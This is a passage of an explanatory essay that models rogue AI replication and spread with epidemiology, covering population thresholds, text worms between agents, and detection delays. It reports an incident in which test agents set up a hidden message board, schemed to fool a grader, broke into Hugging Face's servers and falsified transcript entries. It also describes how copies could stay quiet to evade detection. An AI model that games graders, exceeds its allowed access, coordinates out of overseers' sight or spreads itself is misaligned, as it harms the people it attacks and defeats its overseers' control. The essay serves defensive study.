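In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents together and finds a 10 per cent chance of success per round. Break-even is 20 per cent, so a population of 16 declines, with an R of one half. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its value. Even so, above about 463 copies, the same model would grow in number, with the same abilities and against the same defences. The laboratory's result would be accurate for 16 agents, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that larger populations would also decline.

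The figure of 463 should not be taken as a forecast, because it moves enormously with small changes in the inputs. Other values in the same formula give these results:

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Removal rate 25 per cent higher | about 2,900 |
| Removal rate 50 per cent higher | about 21,000 |
| Success rate at 16 copies is 15 per cent, not 10 | about 90 |
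| Collaboration gain 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| Collaboration gain 0.069 | about 90 |

The two values of β at the bottom are Crawley and Tanaka's lowest and highest estimates from published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI reported scores for 1, 4 and 16 agents, so each estimate is based on three data points, and the test did not involve setting up new agents. Crawley and Tanaka use the estimates only to check that their formula is not obviously wrong.

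Other assumptions about teamwork give different results. If copies duplicate some of each other's work, the threshold in the example rises to 1,714. If a shared channel limits how much they can coordinate, the threshold is about 550, but with a slightly lower collaboration gain, no population of any size would grow. If crowding makes large groups perform worse, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 copies. This upper limit seems unlikely to protect anyone, since a group that had become too large could split in two.

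A more serious doubt is whether the removal rate would stay constant. A thousand copies that break into servers and message each other are easier to notice than sixteen, and a large outbreak would lead more people to look for them. If the removal rate rises quickly enough with the number of copies, it could cancel the gain from cooperation. Crawley and Tanaka mention this as an extension but do not work it out. But models also improve every few months, and by the same formula, if the success rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 90. At 20 per cent there would be no threshold, and 16 copies would be enough.

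They propose testing groups of increasing size before deploying them, and re-estimating the threshold for each new model. There is currently a wide gap between the group sizes in use and those with published security results. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem in 2026, but its published results for groups on security tasks stop at 16 agents.

### What insect control suggests

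If a threshold exists, it also helps defenders, because they would only have to find enough copies to push the population below the critical size, and it would then shrink by itself. People who fight invasive insects have relied on this idea for years. A female moth in a sparse population may never meet a male, and a colony may be too small to outlast its predators. Suckling, Tobin and colleagues (2012) conclude in *Combining tactics to exploit allee effects for eradication of alien insect populations* that an eradication campaign can succeed without the expense of killing the last individuals.

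The best-studied case is the spongy moth, which strips the leaves from oaks and other trees in the eastern United States. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* (Vercken, Kramer and colleagues, 2011) found evidence in survey data from 1996 to 2008 that colonies at the edge of the moth's range need a minimum area to persist. Occasionally a few moths travel a long way, often with people's belongings, and start a colony ahead of the main population. These colonies greatly speed up the invasion if they grow and merge, but they are the ones most likely to be below the threshold. *Exploiting the Achilles heels of pest invasions* (Liebhold and Tobin, 2010) therefore recommends finding and eradicating them first.

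The American programme Slow the Spread works this way, using about 62,000 traps to locate new colonies. The US Forest Service says it has cut the moth's rate of spread by 83 per cent. The moth is still spreading in North America, however, according to *Slow the spread* (Coleman and Liebhold, 2023). In disease-control terms, the programme has achieved containment, which has taken more than 25 years of continuous work.

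Responders can use an Allee effect by pushing the population below the threshold or by raising the threshold above the current population. Tobin, Berec and Liebhold (2011), in *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions*, discuss tactics that strengthen an existing effect or create a new one. For example, releasing a synthetic version of the female moth's scent makes it harder for males to find females, so a colony needs more moths to sustain itself. The equivalent for rogue AI would be to cut the channels through which copies share discoveries. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, reducing the collaboration gain from 0.035 to 0.025 would make a growing population of 1,000 start to shrink, without anyone first removing any copies.

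The comparison with moths is weaker if a lone AI copy can replace itself. A lone moth can't, because it needs a mate, so a moth population below a threshold size dies out. An AI copy needs no mate. In Palisade's trial, one copy of Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines without help, though the researchers had supplied the targets. If a single copy can find enough targets on its own, its R is above one from the start, and there is no threshold to push the population below. Defenders would then have to remove every copy. The copies' need to cooperate helps defenders only if copies are too weak to spread alone but strong enough to spread together.

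Even then, somebody could push the population above the threshold by releasing a thousand copies at once. Unlike moths, copies whose numbers have fallen below it could also stop trying to spread, keep quiet and wait for new arrivals or a better model.

### Controls that work separately and fail together

Cadotte's other counterexamples show how a defender can measure an R below one and still face a growing population. They are mathematical proofs with numbers chosen to make the point, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

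One of them resembles the Allee effect but involves two kinds of copy. For example, one kind might be good at stealing passwords and the other at finding computing power. Alone, each kind shrinks by a quarter every generation. When both are present, each raises the other's rate of copying, up to a maximum of 1.5 successors per copy. If the population starts with one unit of each kind (a unit could be a thousand copies), it grows from 2 units to about 128 in 15 generations. Either kind alone would have fallen to about one hundredth of a unit, so a laboratory that tested the two models separately would pass them both. If both kinds start below a quarter of a unit, they shrink even when they are together.

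In another example, defenders fail because they switch between two measures, either of which would work if they kept to it. Suppose that copies run either in data centres or on household devices, and that each makes two new copies, always on the other type of machine. Defenders have the staff to clear only one type per generation, before the copies there can reproduce. If they stay in the data centres, they remove the new copies that arrive from household devices, and the population is gone within two generations. The same happens if they stay with the household devices. But if they switch every generation with the wrong timing, the copies are always on the type of machine the defenders have just left, and the population doubles every generation.

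The example is extreme, since real copies would not always jump to the other type of machine, but Cadotte shows that the result does not depend on this. In a milder version, every copy leaves some successors of both types under either measure. Either measure alone cuts the population almost in half per generation in the long run, but strictly alternating between them still doubles it.

He also gives two remedies. In the milder version, holding each measure for at least two generations before switching ensures that the population dies out, though it may rise briefly after a switch. The other is to give each type of machine a weight and check that every measure reduces the same weighted total. If they all do, defenders can apply the measures in any order.

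Using both at once would presumably be better still, if there are enough people. Blackwood, Berec and colleagues (2012), in *Bioeconomic synergy between tactics for insect eradication*, found in their models that some pairs of tactics eradicate an insect pest sooner together than either does alone. But adding predators to other tactics cost more and achieved about the same as pesticide or mating disruption by itself.

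The remaining counterexample involves selection. Suppose that 90 per cent of a company's agents have a 1 per cent chance of producing an unauthorised copy at each opportunity, and the other 10 per cent have a 51 per cent chance. The average is 6 per cent, below the company's limit of 11 per cent. If agents in the second group also each leave twice as many descendants as the others, their share of the population grows, and the average rises to 10 per cent after one generation and 16 per cent after two. The company's safety assessment is then out of date, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

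Selection works like this only if copies differ and pass their differences on. Exact copies of one weights file would give selection little to act on, but agents also inherit instructions and notes, which they can rewrite.

### The missing measurements

The equations are old and reliable, but we have almost none of the numbers required to apply them to rogue AI. Laboratory tests such as the one in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* measure how often an agent completes the whole copying sequence. To calculate the copying rate b from this success rate, we would also need to know how many suitable targets a copy can find in a day on the real internet.

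The removal rate m is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the defenders as much as on the copies. The number of escapes per day is also unknown. It may be zero at present, but the companies best placed to count escapes can count only those they notice. For cooperation, the three-point estimates of β concern a different task, and Crawley and Tanaka say their model cannot show whether any existing group of agents is near a threshold. Researchers have begun to measure a separate quantity, the rate at which unsafe behaviour passes between agents that are already running.

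Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. A security team could try to remove a worm like the Toronto group's prototype while it ran on an isolated network, which would give a first value for m. Repeating the trial with 16, 64 and 256 cooperating copies would show whether R rises with the number of copies. Estimating how many vulnerable machines a copy would find outside the laboratory is harder, because releasing one would be irresponsible.

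## Can rogue behaviour spread without any model being copied?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing hundreds of AI agents separately when they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. OpenAI had started all of these agents itself. The group of attackers grew because agents that were already running took up a plan that other agents had written down.

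### How a plan passes between agents

Unsafe behaviour spreads through an agent's context, which is the text its model is working from. This includes the agent's instructions, the results of its earlier steps and anything it has read. Another agent's plan can steer the agent much as an instruction from its owner would if the plan gets into that text. The plan can arrive in a message or a shared file. It can also be stored in the agent's long-term memory, a set of saved notes that the agent reloads whenever it starts.

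Clearing the context removes the plan, so it counts as a recovery, but it leaves no immunity. The agent restarts with the same weights and tendencies, and if the plan is still in a shared folder, the agent can read it and follow it again. Clearing the context also doesn't delete saved notes. *AgentWorm* followed 90 infected agents through five restarts each, and no agent removed the hostile text from its own settings.

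Giving agents separate tasks does not necessarily isolate them from each other. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, two supposedly separate agents ran on the same network by default, and the researchers could read a file in one agent's environment from the other's. Switching off the network stopped this.

### The Hugging Face incident

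The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to retrieve the string. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, intending each to work alone. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

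Agents had been leaving each other messages for months. In May, an agent in training left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By early July the agents' activity had crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and blocked the method agents had used to take control of it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had used a different method to build a new message board in the rebuilt store.

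The main account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that the main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

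The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the flaws. They could have submitted the strings and passed, since OpenAI was not running an automated grader on the record of their work. But the agents assumed that it was, and that the grader would reject the answer, so they set out to fool the grader.

Some agents turned to Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, for clues about the grader. On 10 July one of them found working login details that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the technique and posted it, and hundreds dropped their other work to join in. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to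 part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

Before then, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code that the first group had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. The keys and code had remained there after the first agents were stopped.

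### Contagion or a common cause?

When many people fall ill at once, they may have infected each other or all drunk from the same contaminated well. The July incident has some features of both kinds of outbreak.

Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and most of those on the board had the same problem. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved, compared with 22 per cent of all ExploitGym tasks. Training had also rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and the more serious cases became more frequent over one training run. Many agents might therefore have had the same ideas independently. METR found that two of them separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. Wu and colleagues say the known facts aren't enough to determine how so many agents found the same board.

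The attack itself looks much more like contagion. Only about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, but participation rose above 90 per cent within the day. Few of these agents would have discovered the technique alone. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, though none of them did.

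But the agents already had a motive. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 had an assignment or a role in a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others (many had several reasons). The board mainly gave them a method and a reason to think everyone was now doing this.

The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would respond. The agents that found the board were usually looking for a way to cheat, so they were unusually receptive. Tens of thousands of others never took part, and nobody knows how many would have joined if they had found it.

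The investigation also had limitations. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR used AI agents to analyse them, and it caught these agents making errors. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small tests. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's report addresses how the behaviour arose, but METR did not check its claims. Neither organisation estimated a reproduction number.

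### How readily an agent takes over an unsafe plan

Wu and colleagues tested adoption under controlled conditions in September 2026. They wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent could either complete a job safely or take a prohibited action. In one condition, the agent received a legitimate task. In another, it received a direct request to take the prohibited action. In the third, it inherited a job already begun by a different model that had been modified to refuse less. The record of that model's work ended just before the prohibited action, and the only new instruction was to continue. The researchers counted harm only if the tested agent then took the action itself.

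In the main tests, agents did so in 0 to 5 per cent of scenarios on normal tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent after inheriting the unsafe work. The inherited work also led to harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often than the direct request did. Training a model to refuse bad requests evidently protects it less well against continuing bad work already in progress.

A large group of agents will nearly always include at least one that starts the behaviour on its own. If one agent in 10,000 would invent a forbidden shortcut unprompted, then 30,000 agents working separately have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one case. If 40 per cent of the agents exposed to the shortcut then adopt it, each adopter would need to reach an average of 2.5 others to keep the behaviour going, compared with about 1.05 if 95 per cent adopt it.

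Those adoption rates are probably too high for ordinary messages. The agents in the experiment saw the unsafe work as the earlier part of their own job, with the next step already prepared, which is a much stronger influence than a stranger's note. Each scenario ran only once per condition, so 5 per cent means a single scenario. No recipient could pass the plan on, so the experiment could not show a full outbreak or yield an estimate of R, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

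### Worms made of text

Two other experiments did track unsafe text as it passed from agent to agent. The researchers designed the text to spread, so both experiments measured what a deliberate attacker could achieve.

*AgentWorm* tested OpenClaw agents with five different models. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40 per cent with the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, to 84 per cent with the least resistant, Minimax-M2.5. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the attack's text, carried out its harmful command after a restart and passed the text on. Agents using Kimi-K2.5 passed the text on in 55 per cent of trials but carried out the command in only 48 per cent. An agent whose filters block the harmful command can therefore still spread the text, as a healthy carrier spreads a disease, and checking only for damage would miss it.

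The experiment also showed that the text spread less far when each agent had to write it out again. The wording became vaguer, and the average chain reached three agents. When the text travelled in a web page or an add-on, it stayed the same at every step, and the average chain reached more than four agents out of a possible five.

From these results, *AgentWorm* projects that about 95 per cent or more of a population of 40,000 agents would stay infected indefinitely. This follows from the assumption that people clean only 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, not from the paper's per-cycle reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2, which leave out recovery. A cleaned agent goes straight back to talking with five peers, nearly all of them infected. Even with the most resistant model, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the five reinfects it in the next cycle.

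The assumed clean-up rate largely determines the result. The paper's own formula gives these long-run levels:

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | Share infected, Kimi-K2.5 | Share infected, Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 37% | 58% |
| 70% | 0% | 27% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

With Kimi-K2.5, each infected agent infects two more in a cycle, which triples the total, so defenders have to clean more than two-thirds of infected agents each cycle to make the number fall. With Minimax-M2.5, they have to clean about 81 per cent. *AgentWorm* concludes from the 50 per cent case that cleaning alone cannot prevent a widespread infection, but its formula shows only that cleaning has to be very fast. Whether that is practical depends on how long a cycle lasts, because cleaning 81 per cent of infected agents is much easier in a week than in an hour.

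Closing the route would be more reliable. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach and change, stopped the attack completely in the tests. The researchers also examined public configurations and found none with the controls that would break the cycle switched on.

Hostile text can also spread without direct contact between agents, through the documents their owners exchange. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, it reached 60 to 80 per cent of personal assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight steps. The team had tuned the attack separately for each model. The main version of the attack relied on a server run by the attacker to restore the full text in each new document. Without the server, the text degraded as assistants summarised and paraphrased it. An organisation would therefore block the most effective version of the attack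 by stopping its assistants from sending documents to unknown servers.

How far such text can spread depends heavily on how people work. Over the whole simulation, the average assistant received 1.2 documents from other assistants in the least busy workplaces and households, and 4.6 in the busiest. At 1.2, even an attack that never failed would have had trouble sustaining itself.

### Superspreading

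Averages like these can hide large differences between agents. In superspreading, a small share of cases causes most new infections. Agents seem especially prone to it, because one message on a shared board can reach hundreds of readers while a private note reaches one.

Suppose each infected agent infects two others on average. If every agent infects exactly two, the outbreak never dies out by itself. If instead four in five infect nobody and the fifth infects ten, the average is still two, but an outbreak that starts with one random agent dies out 83 per cent of the time. The outbreaks that survive grow very quickly. A security team that had watched several unsafe plans die out could easily underestimate the next one.

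Superspreading also makes targeted protection far more efficient. In the second case, defenders who protected agents at random would have to protect half of them to stop the growth. If they could recognise the strong spreaders, they would have to protect only half of those, which is a tenth of all agents.

Rogue behaviour spreads most through agents whose output many others read or obey. METR describes one coordinator in the July incident that sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often delegated parts of the work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Removing it on its first day might have slowed the group, but by 11 July removing it probably would not have, because its share had fallen to about 5 per cent and other coordinators had taken over. The eleven most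 important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then dropped sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so we can't tell from the drop how much the coordinators mattered.

The board was a better target than any single agent. According to METR, OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package store, so closing it would have cut most contacts at once. The equivalent for OpenClaw agents is the public marketplace for add-ons. In *AgentWorm*'s trials, malicious add-ons succeeded 82 per cent of the time, more often than any other route, and one check at the marketplace could protect every agent that installs from it.

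Defenders can also make each agent less receptive. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the software and instructions from its coding product, which tell them to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This comes closer to immunity than clearing the context does, because the instructions are reloaded after every restart. Nobody has reported whether models still follow them when hundreds of other agents urge the opposite.

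Closing a channel requires more than deleting its messages. OpenAI's rebuild in early July erased every message, but the agents had a new board two days later because they could still write to a place that other agents could read. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package store from the agents' environment.

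## Can an outbreak be found early enough?

Some of OpenAI's staff knew weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that agents were using the package store as a message board. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent doing this about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to the board, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. The attack began two weeks later.

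Whether people detect an outbreak early enough depends on how far it has spread by the time they act, and epidemiologists have a rule for judging when it has spread too far.

### Spread before symptoms

SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, killed at least 800 people in 2003. Health workers stopped it without a vaccine, by isolating patients and quarantining the people they might have infected. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Fraser, Riley and colleagues studied why this worked and whether it would work against other diseases. They concluded that success depends on both R and θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who don't yet have recognisable symptoms or never develop any.

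Suppose each case infects R others. It infects θ × R of them before symptoms appear and (1 − θ) × R afterwards. Perfect isolation, starting the moment symptoms appear, prevents all of the later infections and none of the earlier ones. Each case then infects θ × R others, and the outbreak shrinks if that number is below one:

θ < 1/R

In practice, isolation misses some people. If it works for a fraction ε of cases, each case infects R × (1 − ε + εθ) others on average, and the outbreak shrinks only if this number is below one.

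Fraser and colleagues estimated R and θ for four diseases. The last column applies their rule.

| Disease | R | Spread before symptoms (θ) | Perfect isolation works if θ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | 25 to 50% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 10 to 25% |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30 to 50% | 5% at the highest R |
| HIV | up to about 5 | 80 to 100% | 20% at the highest R |

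Isolation alone can stop SARS. It may or may not stop smallpox, but the model predicts success if health workers also trace contacts. The influenza figure of 21 is an upper limit from one outbreak in a boys' boarding school, but even perfect isolation would fail to stop influenza with an R of just 3.5. HIV spreads no more readily than smallpox by these estimates, but isolation would fail against it at any R above 1.25 because people carry the virus for years before they fall ill.

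Delays in isolation after symptoms appear are as harmful as a lack of symptoms, so Fraser and colleagues count any transmission before isolation as part of θ. Late in Hong Kong's outbreak, SARS patients still waited two days or more to enter hospital. SARS control could tolerate this delay because the amount of virus in a patient peaked 5 to 10 days after the illness began. OpenAI's agents had visible symptoms on 27 June, but everything that spread through the board in the next two weeks still counts towards θ.

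### At most a fifth of the offspring

A rogue AI population with an R of 5 will shrink only if fewer than a fifth of a copy's offspring, on average, appear before defenders detect and remove it. That assumes removal always works. If it works for nine copies in ten, the limit falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If it works for only eight in ten, the population won't shrink even if defenders detect every copy before it reproduces.

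The number of days this allows depends on when in its life a copy reproduces. In the earlier example, the population doubles every 5 days, and copies survive for 30 days on average. If they reproduce at a steady rate, defenders have about six and a half days from the moment each copy starts.

With the same R of 5, defenders could have more time or much less, depending on when a copy sets up its successors. If it first spends ten days gathering money and computing power, defenders have at least ten days. If it sets up all five successors on its first afternoon, they have an hour at most. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour per copy, so the one-hour deadline is technically possible wherever suitable targets are easy to find.

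### What a copy would show, and to whom

A rogue copy has to compute, move files, obtain machines and find new targets, and each of these leaves traces. Different people see them.

| Sign | Who can see it | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that stay busy day and night | The machine's owner, the cloud provider | Ordinary AI work |
| Transfer of a very large file | The owner's network staff, the internet provider, the website that hosts the file | Backups, or staff downloading an open-weight model |
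| Unusual payments for servers | The cloud provider, the payment company, the account holder | A new or fast-growing customer |
| Traffic that probes many machines | The owners of those machines, internet providers, researchers who monitor unused addresses | Security research, or ordinary malware |

None of these signs is as distinctive as a smallpox rash, but several together are more suspicious than one alone. An example would be a server that normally runs a website but downloads 119 gigabytes, runs its chips at full load and starts probing neighbouring machines.

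According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security records, and it detected the July attack by correlating several signals. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked this work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The attacking agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

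When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know where the attack had come from or which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about other activity, inside OpenAI's systems. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. For several days, each company had held part of the evidence without knowing that the other had the rest.

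### Minutes for Code Red, days for AI copies

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and it infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Most owners took sixteen days to repair the flaw, and thousands of machines still had it six weeks later. When the Slammer worm was released in January 2003, the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, before anyone could have organised a response.

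In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how fast defenders would have to react to keep a worm like Code Red from infecting more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day. They first assumed that every machine on the internet took part in the defence. If defenders blocked infected machines one at a time, they had to react within 20 minutes.

This deadline follows from the same rule that applies to disease. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second, and about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so it needed about 20 minutes to find its first victim. Defenders who blocked infected machines before then kept the average number of new infections per machine below one.

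If defenders instead blocked all traffic containing the worm's code, they had two hours. They needed only one sample of the code to stop every infected machine at once.

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone took part. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering by three quarters of customer networks still let the worm reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through them. But a worm ten times as fast as Code Red spread through the few routes that even the 100 largest providers didn't cover, so they could not keep infections below 18 per cent however quickly they reacted.

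An AI population on household devices would grow far more slowly than Code Red did. In the simulation, Code Red's numbers doubled about every 14 minutes at first. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of a few days, several hundred times longer. At one doubling every five days, a single copy would need about three months to become 360,000. Moore and colleagues dismissed software repairs as a defence during an outbreak because people need days to write and test them. Against a population that takes days to double, repairs could arrive in time to help. Owners would have to install them faster than they did in 2001, though, because a population that doubles every five days grows ninefold in sixteen.

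This advantage could disappear on powerful servers. If copies there found new targets as fast as Palisade's agents could take them over, the number of copies would double about every hour, and defenders would again need to respond automatically.

Filtering by content may also be less useful than against Code Red, which attacked every machine in the same way. The Toronto worm works out a new approach for each target. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm looks different on every machine, filtering by content is no better than blocking infected machines one at a time. The weights might still be identical in every copy, so owners could search their disks for them. But if the weights belong to a popular open-weight model, the search would also find copies that thousands of people had downloaded legitimately.

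### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best figures on detection come from intrusions by people. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates serious break-ins. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders in its 2025 cases had gone undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions that used one particular backdoor lasted 393 days on average. The Hacker News' *Hackers Hid Vasilek Backdoor in VMware Tools During 2-Year Russian Healthcare Intrusion* (2026) describes a case that lasted almost two years.

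In the example with an R of 5, even 14 days is too slow. If owners removed every copy exactly 14 days after it started, each would already have set up 1.9 successors on average. If removal took 122 days, the average would be 5.1, about the same as with no detection.

The 14-day median is probably too optimistic for a rogue copy. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and 44 per cent of those involving ransomware, the victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. A rogue copy would have no reason to announce itself. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet. But they are biased in the other direction too, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never need to call Mandiant.

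Late detection also makes it harder to find the other copies. Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that these organisations can't tell how the attacker got in after a year-long intrusion. In a rogue AI outbreak, the deleted logs might have shown which machine set up the discovered copy and which other machines to check.

Illicit cryptocurrency mining is a closer comparison in one respect, because it puts the same heavy, sustained load on computers that a rogue model would. Criminals break into other people's computers and use them to earn digital money. BetaNews' *Cryptojacking* describes this as a noisy activity that should stand out at most companies, yet criminals have profited from it for more than a decade. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana, 2019) analysed 1.2 million malicious mining programs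 from 2007 to 2019 and linked more than 4.4 per cent of Monero, a popular cryptocurrency, to illicit mining.

No median detection time comparable to Mandiant's seems to exist for mining. Quist, who studied illicit mining at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told CoinDesk in 2021 that miners on cloud servers may run until the customer notices an inflated bill. If the customer is billed monthly, that could be weeks after the mining starts. Cloud Security Alliance's *7 Cloud Security Lessons from the AWS Crypto Mining Campaign* describes attackers who often had mining software running within minutes of gaining access, long before a cost alert could appear.

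Cryptomining malware has also infected machines that would be useful to a rogue AI. Markovic (2026) reports in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* that most of the infected servers ran AI tools such as Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Some of these servers presumably have chips powerful enough to run a capable model.

### Closer to smallpox or to HIV?

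Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that today's large models need so much computing power and storage that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Hintze did not test the claim. The record of illicit cryptocurrency mining counts against it, since heavy use of a machine is easy to see but many owners don't look for it.

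A better argument for optimism is that defenders need to notice only one copy to learn that an outbreak exists. Suppose owners take a median of 14 days to notice a copy, with the same chance of noticing it each day, and the population doubles every five days. There is an even chance that somebody has noticed a copy by about day 8, when around three are running. With a median of 122 days, the chance is even by about day 21, when around 18 copies are running, which is still few enough for investigators to pursue one by one.

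Early detection helps a lot when R is low. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* models the spread of a dangerous strain after such an escape. With an R below 1.5, fewer than 10 per cent of escapes in the model lead to an epidemic, and most of the escapes that do are never detected. People who detect a release in time almost always contain it, usually after about three infections. An AI company that knew one of its agents had escaped would have a similar advantage, because it would know which model to look for and when it got out.

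But whoever notices the first copy also has to recognise it as part of an outbreak. An owner who finds an unfamiliar program using all the computing power will probably assume it is a cryptocurrency miner, wipe the machine and tell nobody. OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert of 27 June in a similar way. The calculation also assumes that owners notice copies independently, but copies of the same model may behave so similarly that if one owner's monitoring misses them, most other owners' will too.

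Even after somebody recognises the outbreak, most of it may be invisible. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2016), in *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics*, argue that counting people with symptoms is not enough to predict reliably whether a few early cases will become a major epidemic. In the example that doubles every five days, if a copy became recognisable 14 days after it started, only about 9 per cent of the running copies would be recognisable, because most copies in a growing population are young.

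A copy that avoided attention, whether by design or because it did little, would spread more like HIV. Suppose it set up one successor every two months and survived for ten months. Its R would again be 5, and the population would double about every seven weeks. That is far slower than Slammer, but defenders would have to recognise each copy within about two months, from very little activity. Mandiant's figures show that organisations typically take twice as long to find intruders engaged in espionage.

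The comparison with smallpox is fairest for a large model on a company's servers, where each copy moves huge files and occupies expensive chips that somebody pays for. The owner of an infected television box may notice only a slow picture, and the internet provider is the only other party likely to notice anything. Copies on these boxes would spread more slowly, but they could be harder to find in time because people monitor such devices the least.

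Nobody has measured θ for AI copies. Fraser and colleagues say that investigators can estimate it for a disease from the first few hundred cases, by recording whether each person who passed on the infection had symptoms at the time. Researchers could measure θ for AI copies in the same isolated-network trial they would use to measure the removal rate, by counting how many successors each copy had set up before ordinary monitoring software raised an alarm.

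## Can defenders treat only the machines around each copy?

When responders find a rogue copy, there may be others, and nobody can check every computer in the world for them. Health workers had the same difficulty with smallpox. In the late 1960s they learned to stop outbreaks by finding each patient and vaccinating the people nearby, which epidemiologists call a ring strategy. Its success against AI copies would depend mostly on whether responders can identify the machines around a copy and how quickly they can check them.

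### How rings ended smallpox

In 1964 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for vaccinating everyone in countries with smallpox. The committee assumed that the disease was contagious enough to reach any unprotected group. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) describes how field workers in West Africa came to doubt that assumption.

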